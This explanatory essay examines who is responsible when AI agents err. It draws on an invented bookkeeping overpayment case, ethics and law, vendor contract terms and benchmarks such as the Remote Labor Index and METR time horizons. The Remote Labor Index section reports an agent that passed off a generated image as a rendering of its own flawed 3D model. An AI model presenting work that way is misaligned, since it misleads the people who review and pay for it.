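# Responsibility of human supervisors for errors made by AI agents

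## AI agents, their supervisors and the meanings of responsibility

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as email, databases or code. Companies now give agents work that employees used to do, often with a person directing the agent or checking its output. Courts cannot fine an agent and professional bodies cannot revoke its right to practise, so when an agent's mistake does harm, a person or an organisation has to answer for it. Who that is depends on the facts and on what "answer for it" means.

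In an invented case, a bookkeeping firm pays bills on behalf of small businesses. A clerk tells the firm's AI accounts agent to settle a restaurant's invoices for the month. A fish supplier's invoice is for £4,150, but the agent drafts a payment of £41,500. A payments manager approves it along with several dozen others that afternoon, and the money leaves the restaurant's account. A week later the supplier is insolvent, and the restaurant has lost the £37,350 it overpaid.

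The clerk runs the agent. The payments manager is the reviewer, and her approval, or sign-off, releases the money. Both are supervisors, a word that covers anyone who assigns an agent's work, watches it, or reviews and approves its output. The finance director, who is senior to the payments manager, decided how many payments one person should review in an afternoon. The firm is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work and gives it access to bank accounts. The vendor is the company that built or sold the agent or the model under it. The vendor is often several companies. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates model developers, platform providers, tool providers and the firms that assemble a finished application. A company that builds its own agent and then uses it is both vendor and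 deployer.

### What makes software an agent

The term "AI agent" has no agreed definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare the definitions of two leading vendors. OpenAI's focuses on the result, a system that gets tasks done independently for the user, while Anthropic's focuses on control, a system in which the model directs its own process and tool use. The two overlap a good deal, and IMDA, which also finds no consensus, lists much the same features: some independent planning, deciding and acting, over multiple steps, towards a goal set by a user. "Agentic AI" is a looser term. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves it for systems of several coordinated agents that work for long periods with little supervision.

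A chatbot produces an answer and stops. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent as working in a loop: it plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. In Anthropic's example, an agent processes a batch of travel receipts by transcribing each one, categorising the expense and submitting it. If the company's system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding a cap, the agent may ask whether to look up the expense policy before it tries again. In the bookkeeping firm, a chatbot that misread the fish invoice would have put a wrong figure on a screen, and the clerk would have had to type that figure into the bank's payment form. The agent fills in the form itself, so the clerk no longer handles the figure at that step.

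Anthropic breaks an agent into four components: the model, the instructions and guardrails around it (the "harness"), the tools it can use, and the environment in which it runs. This matters for blame because different parties control different components. The vendor trained the model, while the bookkeeping firm chose to connect the agent to a bank and may have written the rule about which payments to flag. IMDA similarly distinguishes an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how much it decides for itself about how to do it). For example, an agent with permission only to read invoices can misread one but cannot pay it.

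### Three ways to supervise

Deployers choose how much of an AI agent's work a person sees. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of deployed systems published in 2026, uses a scale that grades an agent's autonomy by the role left to the user. From least to most autonomy for the agent, the user is an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

A supervisor can approve each action before it happens. The payments manager does this, and IMDA names payments among the irreversible actions that should have a human checkpoint. But Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in agents that interrupt people less, reports that when a task takes dozens of actions, users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated approval requests. Its coding product therefore offers a mode in which the user approves a whole plan at the start. This suits some work better than others. A plan to "pay the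 restaurant's outstanding invoices" would have looked sensible, but it would not have included the wrong figure.

A supervisor can instead watch the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that stepping in requires enough understanding to recognise that action is needed and enough control to carry it out. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) draws on older research into automated control rooms to argue that monitoring is the part of a supervisor's job that people do worst over time, because their attention drifts and they get used to anomalies.

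A supervisor can also let the agent finish and check a sample of its work afterwards, such as one payment in twenty at the end of the month. Sampling can expose a recurring fault, and sometimes a pattern that no single approval would have revealed. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that manages a professor's diary and has a decent reason for each meeting it declines, but most of the people it turns away in one week are students seeking supervision. By the time a check reveals the pattern, those students have already gone without supervision, just as the restaurant's money has already gone by the time a check finds the error.

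Baum and colleagues conclude that approving every action defeats the purpose of having an agent, while reviewing only patterns is too coarse to prevent many harms. They want supervisors to do more beforehand by writing down the agent's purposes, its limits, the considerations it should respect and the conditions under which it must hand back to a person. They make a philosophical argument using an invented secretary and don't measure how well such rules work. But they do identify a kind of supervision that we would miss if we looked only at the moment of the error. For example, the bookkeeping firm could have told the agent in advance to stop at any payment more than double the supplier's usual bill.

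These arrangements can run side by side, with different people in charge of each. Gaube and colleagues propose a scheme in which one person corrects individual outputs, developers look for faults across many outputs, and compliance officers enforce rules and contracts. Gaube and colleagues also warn that a badly designed arrangement can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

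### Four senses of "responsible"

That warning makes sense only because "responsible" has more than one meaning. If the restaurant's owner asks who was responsible for the lost £37,350, the question could mean at least four different things.

One meaning of responsibility is causal. The agent produced the wrong figure and the payments manager approved it. Without both, the money would not have moved. The clerk's instruction and the vendor's decision to sell the product were also causes. An outcome has many causes, and a person can be one of them without having done anything wrong.

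Another meaning is whose job it was to prevent the error. This responsibility exists before anything goes wrong, and even if nothing does. In the example it belongs most obviously to the payments manager, but organisations can split it. IMDA describes how PwC Singapore, a professional services firm, did so for a group of agents that draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" answers for whether the tool suits the purpose and has proper oversight, a risk team advises on controls, an in-house AI team maintains the guardrails, and staff must check and approve a draft before using it.

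Responsibility can also mean blame, which is a judgment about a person's conduct. Suppose the approval screen showed only the payee and the due date, and the finance director's quota left twenty seconds for each payment. The payments manager failed at her job, yet much of the blame seems to belong to the director. If the quota were the same but the screen had flagged the sum in red as ten times the usual bill, and she had approved the payment anyway, the blame would move back to her.

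Liability means being legally required to pay compensation or subject to punishment. The bookkeeping firm might have to reimburse the restaurant under its contract even if every employee behaved reasonably. So on one version of the facts, the agent's output caused the loss, the payments manager had the job of preventing it, the finance director deserves most of the blame, and the firm has to reimburse the restaurant.

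Baum and colleagues argue for another kind of responsibility, between blame and liability, which they call strict moral answerability. On this view, a person who delegated to an agent and had a chance to take precautions owes those affected an explanation, whether or not she was at fault. When a manager who did nothing wrong says "I take responsibility", people probably understand it in something like this sense.

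### Control, knowledge and a real alternative

Philosophers usually attach conditions to blame. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gives a standard version, in which a person is responsible only if she had control over what she did and its consequences, knew the relevant facts, and could freely choose among suitable alternatives. The payments manager had a kind of control, because she could reject the payment. Whether she had the relevant knowledge depends on what the screen displayed and on whether she ought to have opened the invoice, since ignorance is a weaker excuse when a person could easily have found out. Whether she had a real alternative depends on what would have happened if she had spent five minutes on each payment.

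Matthias worries that with some machines nobody meets these conditions. He starts from how people ordinarily divide responsibility for a tool. The manual specifies what the machine will do, and an operator who uses it as specified takes over control and responsibility. If a candle burns normally and the house catches fire, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. This division fails for machines that learn, because neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what they will do. Matthias imagines an elevator system that keeps adjusting itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a costly meeting. The operator gave no faulty command. The manufacturer can reply that the system had changed its own settings since installation, so nobody could have foreseen this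 failure. Blaming either would be unjust, and Matthias named this situation the responsibility gap.

The elevator keeps learning while it is in use. Many of today's agents run on models that the vendor trained before release, and the model does not change from one invoice to the next, though the agent may store notes from earlier work. Only part of the argument therefore applies to these agents, the part about neural networks in general. The makers of neural networks train them by example, cannot directly read what a network has learned, and have to infer it from tests.

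A more serious objection is that Matthias asks whether people could foresee the particular error, rather than the risk of error. Although nobody at the bookkeeping firm could have predicted that the agent would misread this invoice on this day, anyone who had tested it could have predicted that it would misread some invoices. Matthias dismisses known error rates because a statistic is no guarantee against the particular error. That is true, but a person can be at fault for running a known risk without knowing when the error will happen. He concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevators in his example without proper warnings, but he sets this aside as a separate issue, though for agents it may be the main one. The responsibility gap looks narrower when we consider the earlier decisions to sell, buy and connect the machine, but it doesn't close in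 every case, because sometimes those decisions were reasonable too.

Matthias also rejects what he calls the trivial solution, in which a human expert verifies the machine's output and assumes responsibility for it. His example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist, and he reasons that if an expert were available for every machine, nobody would need the machine. Deployers of agents have adopted the trivial solution anyway, as in the case of the payments manager.

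### The moral crumple zone

Matthias feared that nobody would be blamed. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, observed a nearly opposite problem. After accidents with automated systems, people tend to blame someone, usually the nearest human operator, even when that person had little control. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

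Elish's main cases are the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, the control room had no direct gauge for a crucial water level, and a wrong indirect reading led the operators to shut off emergency pumps that should have stayed on. Early newspaper headlines blamed human error. On Flight 447, ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they mishandled a recoverable stall. All 228 people on board died. American coverage concentrated on the pilots and mentioned further down that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors on that model. Elish objects to explanations that stop at the operators' mistakes, though she does not deny that they made them. She extends this criticism to newer machines, including the Uber test car whose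 safety driver faced possible charges after it killed a pedestrian in 2018.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) stress in *Unsafe at any AUC* that accidents result from a combination of factors and can happen even when every component works to specification, so "operator error" rarely explains them fully. A few famous accidents cannot show how often operators are blamed unfairly, however, and Elish herself describes a counterexample. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame went to its software and its manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and the press learned of the accidents only after investigators had spent months on the cause.

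The payments manager is more exposed to blame than those technicians were. The approval log records her name and the time she clicked, but probably not the quota or what was missing from the screen.

### What the law adds

Elish writes about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, though she expects those perceptions to influence liability. Courts have their own tests, most of which are much older than AI.

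Negligence is the failure to take reasonable care where the law requires it. A claimant must generally show that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person in that position would have, and thereby caused the loss. The test applies to the conduct of people and companies, so the restaurant would ask whether the firm took reasonable care in setting up and checking its agent, as a Canadian tribunal asked about an airline's chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*.

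Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If the payments manager was negligent, the firm is liable for her negligence. An AI agent is not an employee or a legal person, so its error alone does not make the firm vicariously liable. The firm can still be liable under a separate rule, the non-delegable duty, because some duties stay with whoever owes them, no matter who or what performs the task.

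Product liability law makes a manufacturer responsible for harm caused by a defective product, often without requiring proof of carelessness. It mainly covers injury and damage to property, so it would usually not cover a purely financial loss like the restaurant's. Legal systems have also differed on whether software counts as a product.

Apportionment divides fault for one harm among several parties, usually in percentages. A court might assign 70 per cent to the bookkeeping firm, 20 to the vendor and 10 to a restaurant that ignored its own bank alerts. In some places each defendant then owes only its share. In others the restaurant can collect the full 90 per cent from whichever defendant can pay, and that defendant must then try to recover the other's share.

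## OpenAI Frontier: agents sold as coworkers, and what the contracts say

The restaurant has no contract with the company that built the accounts agent, so a court would have to settle any claim between them under general legal rules. The bookkeeping firm's contract with the vendor settles much of any claim between them in advance, and its terms are likely to differ sharply from the vendor's advertising.

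OpenAI launched Frontier on 5 February 2026 as a platform on which companies build, run and manage agents. In the launch announcement, OpenAI (2026) calls these agents "AI coworkers" and invites teams to "hire" them. The product is modelled on how companies treat new staff, with onboarding, feedback and access to only some systems. HP, Intuit, Oracle, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber were among the first customers. Frontier also runs agents that a customer built itself or bought elsewhere, so an agent that makes a mistake may not have come from OpenAI.

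### What the staffing terms mean technically

Onboarding an agent means connecting it to the company's data. Frontier links data warehouses, customer records, ticketing tools and internal applications through what OpenAI calls a semantic layer. This is a shared set of definitions that lets different programs interpret the same data the same way. In the bookkeeping firm, the semantic layer might record that the fish supplier in the invoice folder and supplier 114 in the payments system are the same business. The agent could then compare a new invoice with the supplier's old ones, though nothing guarantees that it would.

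Learning from experience covers two features. Frontier evaluates agents' work so that human managers can see what is going well, and it stores "memories" of past interactions, which a model can receive as context along with a new request. OpenAI does not say in the announcement whether an evaluation changes what an agent does next through new instructions, stored notes, further training of the model or some other means. A deployer would want to know, because a stored note about decimal points helps only if the software retrieves it when the next smudged invoice arrives.

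An agent's identity is its own account, separate from any employee's. Its permissions determine which systems the account can open and what it can do there. Frontier also provides an execution environment, a computer system where the agent can work with files, run code and use other programs.

OpenAI's evidence that all this works consists of customers' results. At one company, agents cut the time engineers spent tracing the cause of each failed hardware test from about four hours to a few minutes. The agent proposes a likely cause and a next step, and an engineer can discard a bad proposal more easily than a company can undo a wrong payment. OpenAI gives no error rate for any of the customers it describes.

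### Why vendors sell teammates

OpenAI is one of many companies that describe AI agents in terms of employment. Microsoft's 2025 Work Trend Index used "agent boss" for a worker who builds, delegates to and manages agents. Salesforce has marketed its agents as "digital labor", and Artisan, a start-up that sells AI sales agents, put up billboards in San Francisco that read "Stop Hiring Humans".

Describing agents as coworkers suits the way vendors would like to charge. Business software usually costs a fixed amount per user. Mayer Brown's *Contracting Opportunities And Challenges For Emerging Agentic AI Companies* (2026) points out that this makes little sense for an agent that processes transactions on its own, since it may deliver value without any users. A vendor that presents the agent as a worker can ask the customer to compare its price with a salary. Suppose the bookkeeping firm pays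 £30 a month for each of ten software users, or £3,600 a year, while a clerk costs it £30,000 a year. An agent priced at £10,000 a year would cost nearly three times as much as the software, but only a third as much as the clerk.

But the comparison with a salary leaves out the cost of supervision. If the payments manager costs the firm £45,000 a year and spends a third of her time checking the agent, the firm pays £15,000 for review, and its saving falls from £20,000 to £5,000. These figures are invented, but any buyer who expects to save a salary has a reason to keep review short, for example through a quota like the finance director's twenty seconds per payment.

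### Is an agent much like an employee?

The analogy has practical benefits. Giving the accounts agent its own account lets the firm trace what it did and shut it off without locking out the clerk, whereas if the agent logs in with the clerk's password, the bank's records will show that the clerk drafted the £41,500 payment. New employees rarely get unlimited authority to make payments, so a manager who thinks of the agent as a new employee may remember to set a limit. A £5,000 limit would have stopped the overpayment. Naming a manager for each agent also means somebody receives the warnings and has the job of acting on them.

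However, administrators have long given ordinary programs their own accounts and restricted permissions without calling them colleagues. The name is also misleading because, unlike an employee, an agent has no job to lose and does not make the firm vicariously liable. Employees also tend to make different mistakes from one another, whereas ten copies of one agent may all misread the same invoice layout. Researchers have tested whether the word "employee" changes how carefully people check an agent's work.

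The word "agent" also lacks the legal meaning it has for an estate agent or a company's sales representative. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) endorses the legal scholar Deborah DeMott's view that the software is an instrument, whatever its sellers call it. The coworker analogy is therefore a useful reminder to restrict and monitor the software, but it doesn't reliably indicate who pays when the software fails.

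### What the customer agrees to

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, contain the most direct contractual language about agents. One section covers "dots", the personal agents that OpenAI launched in autumn 2026, and related agentic features. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, dates this section to 30 September. Under this section, users decide what access, authority and instructions to give the software, and they are responsible for what it does and shares on their behalf. They must provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", including setting limits and reviewing actions and communications. If the agent spends money, the user is responsible for the transaction and must monitor the account and promptly report errors to the bank or payment provider.

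If the bookkeeping firm had used an agent under these terms, it would have been responsible for the £41,500 payment whether or not the payments manager looked at the screen. If nobody had looked, the firm would probably also have failed in its duty of oversight. A private individual who uses a dot to book a holiday is in a simpler position, because she is both deployer and supervisor and has personally accepted responsibility for what the agent does.

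Whether "related agentic features" includes a Frontier coworker is debatable. This may not matter much, because OpenAI's general agreement with businesses has a similar effect. The May 2025 version, which OpenAI replaced with one dated 1 January 2026, made the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for evaluating their accuracy. OpenAI warranted that its services would materially match their documentation, but not that the content would be accurate.

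Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* divide responsibility in much the same way. The customer must evaluate whether outputs suit its purpose, including where human review is appropriate, before using them. The customer is responsible for all activity under its account. Anthropic provides the service and its outputs "as is" and disclaims any warranty that they are accurate, complete or error-free.

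These clauses mostly refer to "outputs", which arguably include an agent's actions as well as its text, because a model acts by producing instructions, such as a payment instruction, that other software carries out. *Agentic AI* (2026), a briefing for buyers by the law firm Clifford Chance, warns that when a supplier tells customers not to rely on outputs, the disclaimer extends to what an agent does.

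### "Solely responsible"

In *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (November 2026), the law firm Dickinson Wright warned businesses that one of the biggest builders of agents had updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" if its AI makes a mistake.

Under OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), customers were already solely responsible for their use of outputs and were to use human review "as appropriate". In August 2023 this took fairly little work, because the output was usually a draft or an answer. It takes far more when an agent makes payments or sends email, because the customer has to arrange for the agent to pause so that someone can check.

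Consumers face similar terms. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat as they stood on 6 November 2025. Two people read each service's terms against 59 questions and resolved disagreements with an adjudicator's help. All six companies disclaimed warranties, and none gave any assurance of accuracy, performance or stability, even to paying customers. The study also found that providers make users solely responsible for whether outputs meet the provider's rules, but give them no information about how the model works and no control over it. Pandit and colleagues argue that consumers therefore have responsibilities they cannot fulfil, and that EU consumer law may treat such terms as unfair.

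They excluded business contracts, in which customers usually have fewer statutory protections but sometimes more bargaining power. Still, the pattern appears to be general. The trade publication Reworked reports that every major business AI provider disclaims the accuracy of outputs, and that Microsoft makes users responsible for how they use Copilot's output.

Other companies that an agent deals with can add their own terms. PromptArmor's *How Vendors Deflect Liability for AI Risk* quotes the terms of the American bank Chase, which hold whoever deploys an agent "responsible for any actions or errors" it causes, even when it exceeds the authority it was given. A firm whose agent pays bills through such a bank would have accepted responsibility for the agent to both the vendor and the bank.

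### How much a customer could recover

If the bookkeeping firm reimbursed the restaurant and tried to recover the £37,350 from the vendor, it would have to show that the vendor broke a promise. That is hard when the vendor never promised accuracy. If the firm succeeded, a cap would limit its damages. Anthropic limits its liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and excludes indirect losses such as lost profits. OpenAI's agreement of 1 January 2026 has the same 12-month cap and a similar exclusion, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*. If the firm paid £500 a month, it could recover at most £6,000, about 16 per cent of its loss.

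Customers can expect even less protection for preview or beta features. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap liability for these features at $1,000 or the previous 12 months' fees, whichever is lower. OpenAI provides its beta services "as-is" and excludes them from its indemnities.

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's costs if a third party sues them. Both vendors indemnify business customers, with exceptions, against claims that the service or its outputs infringe intellectual property. If an agent copies a photographer's picture into a brochure and the photographer sues the customer, the vendor may have to pay. The indemnity does not cover a restaurant that sues because its agent paid a fish supplier ten times too much.

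Anthropic's liability cap does not apply to its indemnity, and neither did OpenAI's in the May 2025 agreement, so both companies have accepted potentially unlimited liability for one kind of harm that their models cause. They plausibly did so because customers would not buy without that protection, and because the vendor chose the training data, which the customer cannot inspect. The customer can't inspect how the model reads an invoice either, but it can check the result against the invoice, whereas it usually cannot check a picture against everything in the training data.

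Customers can also owe indemnities to the vendor. Anthropic's commercial terms require the customer to indemnify Anthropic against third-party claims related to use that violates its usage policy, which forms part of those terms. The policy changed on 12 November 2026. *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Marks & Clerk, explains that the new version requires human oversight of high-impact decisions about people and applies to organisations that build on or deploy Anthropic's models. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports that the overseer must have authority to review and change the model's recommendations. If an insurer lets an agent reject health claims with nobody checking, and a rejected patient sues Anthropic, the insurer may have to pay for Anthropic's defence as well as its own.

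That rule is stricter than a general instruction to review outputs, because the reviewer must have the power to overrule the agent. However, it does not specify how much time she must have.

### The pitch beside the contract

In the Frontier announcement, OpenAI wrote that its platform turns agents into "dependable teammates" and that companies can use them "confidently in sensitive and regulated environments". Its service terms are more cautious. OpenAI does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Clinicians who use its healthcare product should always verify the information and exercise independent judgment, and users of its financial product remain responsible for their decisions.

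The two sets of statements do not strictly contradict each other. OpenAI made the claim about regulated environments while describing identities, permissions and security, and an agent can be tightly restricted and still give wrong answers. But a manager who reads that an agent is a dependable teammate could reasonably conclude that its work needs about as much checking as a competent colleague's. The contract obliges the firm to decide how much checking is enough and to bear the consequences if it decides wrongly. Hunton's *"Rogue" AI Agents*, another law firm's advice to buyers, argues that a vendor should not be able to market agents as ready for business use while disclaiming meaningful responsibility for their unauthorised actions.

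An advertisement does not usually become part of the contract. Anthropic's terms, for example, supersede all other understandings between the parties about the service. A disappointed customer might instead allege that the vendor tricked it into signing. In *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026), Mayer Brown predicts such claims from customers whose agents lack the promised abilities. It also predicts arguments about gross negligence, a serious degree of carelessness that lifts the liability cap in some contracts, including OpenAI's May 2025 agreement. In its example, an agent told to buy 10 chairs at $100 each buys one chair 1,000 times, spending $100,000 instead of $1,000. To get past the cap, the customer would have to show that the vendor was grossly negligent, which the size of the software's mistake does not prove.

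Regulators and injured outsiders can pursue claims outside the contracts. *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers* (Hill, 2026) reports that a senior New York enforcement attorney warned that terms of service might not fully protect an agent's makers if the agent mishandles users' money. The attorney suggested product liability as one basis for consumer lawsuits, though it usually covers only injury and property damage.

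### The vendors' reply

Vendors can answer that the customer makes the decisions that matter. OpenAI's terms for agents start from this premise, since the user chooses the agent's access, authority and instructions. The argument has a good deal of force, because OpenAI says it has worked with more than a million businesses, and it cannot know what each normally pays for fish. The bookkeeping firm knew the usual amount and could have set a payment limit in a few minutes. If vendors had to insure every customer against every error, careful customers would pay higher prices to cover the losses of careless ones.

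The argument is weaker for errors that good permissions cannot prevent. To be useful, the agent must be allowed to read invoices and draft payments. Whether it misreads £4,150 as £41,500 depends largely on the model, which the vendor trained. Clifford Chance calls the usual arrangement contradictory because the supplier largely controls whether the agent behaves properly, while the customer bears the consequences if it breaks the law. Vendors can also change the product after the customer has tested it. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement allowed periodic updates and required notice only if an update materially reduced functionality. An update that made the agent slightly worse at reading handwritten invoices might not have required notice.

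Frontier makes the division even less clear, because OpenAI sends its own engineers to help customers' teams build and run agents. If one of those engineers recommended letting the accounts agent draft payments of any size, it would be odd to treat the permission as the customer's choice alone, even if the customer formally approved it.

A better contract would give each side the risks it can control, and customers with enough bargaining power can already ask for one. Mayer Brown's *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) suggests borrowing from outsourcing contracts, in which a supplier takes over a business process and answers for the results. Ordinary software contracts often guarantee that a system will be available 99.99 per cent of the time, but that doesn't protect the customer from expensive mistakes the system makes while it is running. Mayer Brown proposes measuring results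 instead, for example by requiring the agent to process 99 per cent of invoices correctly. Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* goes further and suggests that the vendor run the agent itself and sell the finished service, so that the vendor remains responsible for quality.

Accuracy targets would not remove the need for supervision. At 99 per cent, an agent that handles 2,000 invoices a month can get 20 wrong and still meet its target, and one of the 20 could be the fish invoice. The target limits the number of errors but not their size, so the firm would still need a person or a rule to catch the large ones.

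Mayer Brown advises vendors to attach a schedule to the contract that lists what the agent may do, which systems it may use and where a person must approve its actions. This would make the division of work explicit, but it would also make the payments manager's review an obligation that her firm owes the vendor. She is not a party to the contract, so it would not by itself make her liable to the vendor if she missed the error. But the vendor could cite her approval, or its absence, as a reason not to compensate her employer, even if the schedule did not limit how many payments she had to approve in an afternoon.

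## What deployed agents do without a person

The more often the agent gets a payment wrong, the fewer payments the payments manager can safely approve in an afternoon. A vendor that advertises its agent as a dependable teammate implies that errors are rare, but tests of the agent's capability, meaning what it can do under controlled conditions, may show that they are more common. The deployer chooses the agent's deployed autonomy, meaning how much it does in real use before a person checks, and can set it well above or below what the tests would justify.

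### Software with people hidden inside

Some vendors have claimed autonomy that their systems did not have. Presto Automation supplied restaurants with a voice system for taking drive-through orders and said publicly that it eliminated the need for people to take them. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found this misleading because the great majority of orders still needed human help. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it not to repeat the violations but imposed no fine, partly because the company was in financial trouble.

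In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud over similar claims. Saniger had raised more than $40 million for the app, which would supposedly use AI to complete purchases on retail websites. Prosecutors allege in the indictment that the app's automation rate was effectively zero and that contractors in the Philippines typed in the orders.

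In both cases the authorities were mainly protecting investors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, acted for customers when it sued Air AI in August 2025. Air AI marketed its conversational software as a replacement for customer service staff, and the FTC alleged that some small businesses lost as much as $250,000. Much of the complaint concerns promises about earnings and refunds, so the case is only partly about what the software could do.

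A false claim of autonomy affects supervision, though none of these cases settles who is responsible for a wrong drive-through order. If call-centre workers were secretly doing the accounts agent's work, the bookkeeping firm would look for a machine's mistakes when it should also worry about tired staff and about strangers reading its clients' invoices. The vendor might also be vicariously liable for its employees' carelessness.

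### Testing agents on freelance projects

Most vendors' claims are vaguer than Presto's, and buyers need an independent measure of what agents can do. One of the most realistic is the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on projects that freelancers have already been paid to complete. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, developed it with Scale Labs, the research arm of a data company. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the developers gathered 550 projects from freelancers on Upwork and kept 240, including architectural plans, animated advertisements, data analysis and web applications. Each project has a written brief, the client's files and the freelancer's finished work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

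Three human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass. When the index launched, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the newest scores, from July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8 per cent, its Opus 4.8 scored 8.3, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3.

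The best agent tested still failed about five projects in six, though its score was more than six times the best score at launch. The pass mark is demanding, because an agent gets no credit even for work that a professional could fix in ten minutes. But the index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client, which is often how a freelancer finds out what the client wants. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in this and similar tests are so self-contained that even high scores would not mean that agents could take over whole jobs.

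In one of the failed projects, the client wanted a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced a crude, misshapen 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that was not rendered from that model. A supervisor who looked only at the picture might well have approved the work. To discover the problem, she would have had to open the 3D file in the right program and know enough to judge it.

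The Center for AI Safety tried to automate this kind of checking with an AI judge, which it tuned to match the human evaluators' 3.3 per cent pass rate on earlier models. On newer models, the judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, while the human evaluators passed 6.25 and 8.33 per cent. The judge mostly ranked the models correctly, but it approved far too many projects. The Center attributes this to the judge having the same weaknesses as the agents it assesses, because judging the work requires operating professional software, which agents do badly. An AI critic was useful earlier in the process, when it sent drafts back for revision. A deployer could therefore reasonably use a second agent to improve the first one's work, but should be wary of letting the second agent give final approval.

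### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures an AI agent's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take a human expert. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs each agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success.

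The curve is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of four hours. Then β is 1, the 90 per cent horizon is about an hour and three quarters, and the 99 per cent horizon is just under ten minutes. An agent that can sometimes do two days' work might therefore be highly dependable only on very short tasks.

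This calculation extends the curve well beyond what anyone has measured. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. It expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to the others. Agents could then do longer tasks reliably, but there would still be a large gap between the tasks they complete half the time and those they complete almost every time.

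The horizons have grown quickly. METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, after it increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had an 80 per cent horizon of about four hours. In May METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable, because its test had too few tasks that challenged the best agents. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, was published on 20 November. METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remained weaker at those that call for judgment. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises press coverage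 of the update.

Outside analysts have found METR's time horizon trend more reliable than the scores of individual models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-ran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time never changed by as much as 10 per cent, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

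A more basic problem with applying time horizons to office work is that they come from METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that took people longer. Agents failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished some long ones in minutes. A clerk can read a smudged invoice in a few seconds, but the bookkeeping firm can infer almost nothing from that about whether its agent will get the figure right.

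An agent with a 50 per cent success rate may still consistently succeed at some tasks and consistently fail at others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks of around that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would not help with the tasks it always fails, but a supervisor who learned which tasks those were could give them to people and check the others less.

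### How small errors add up

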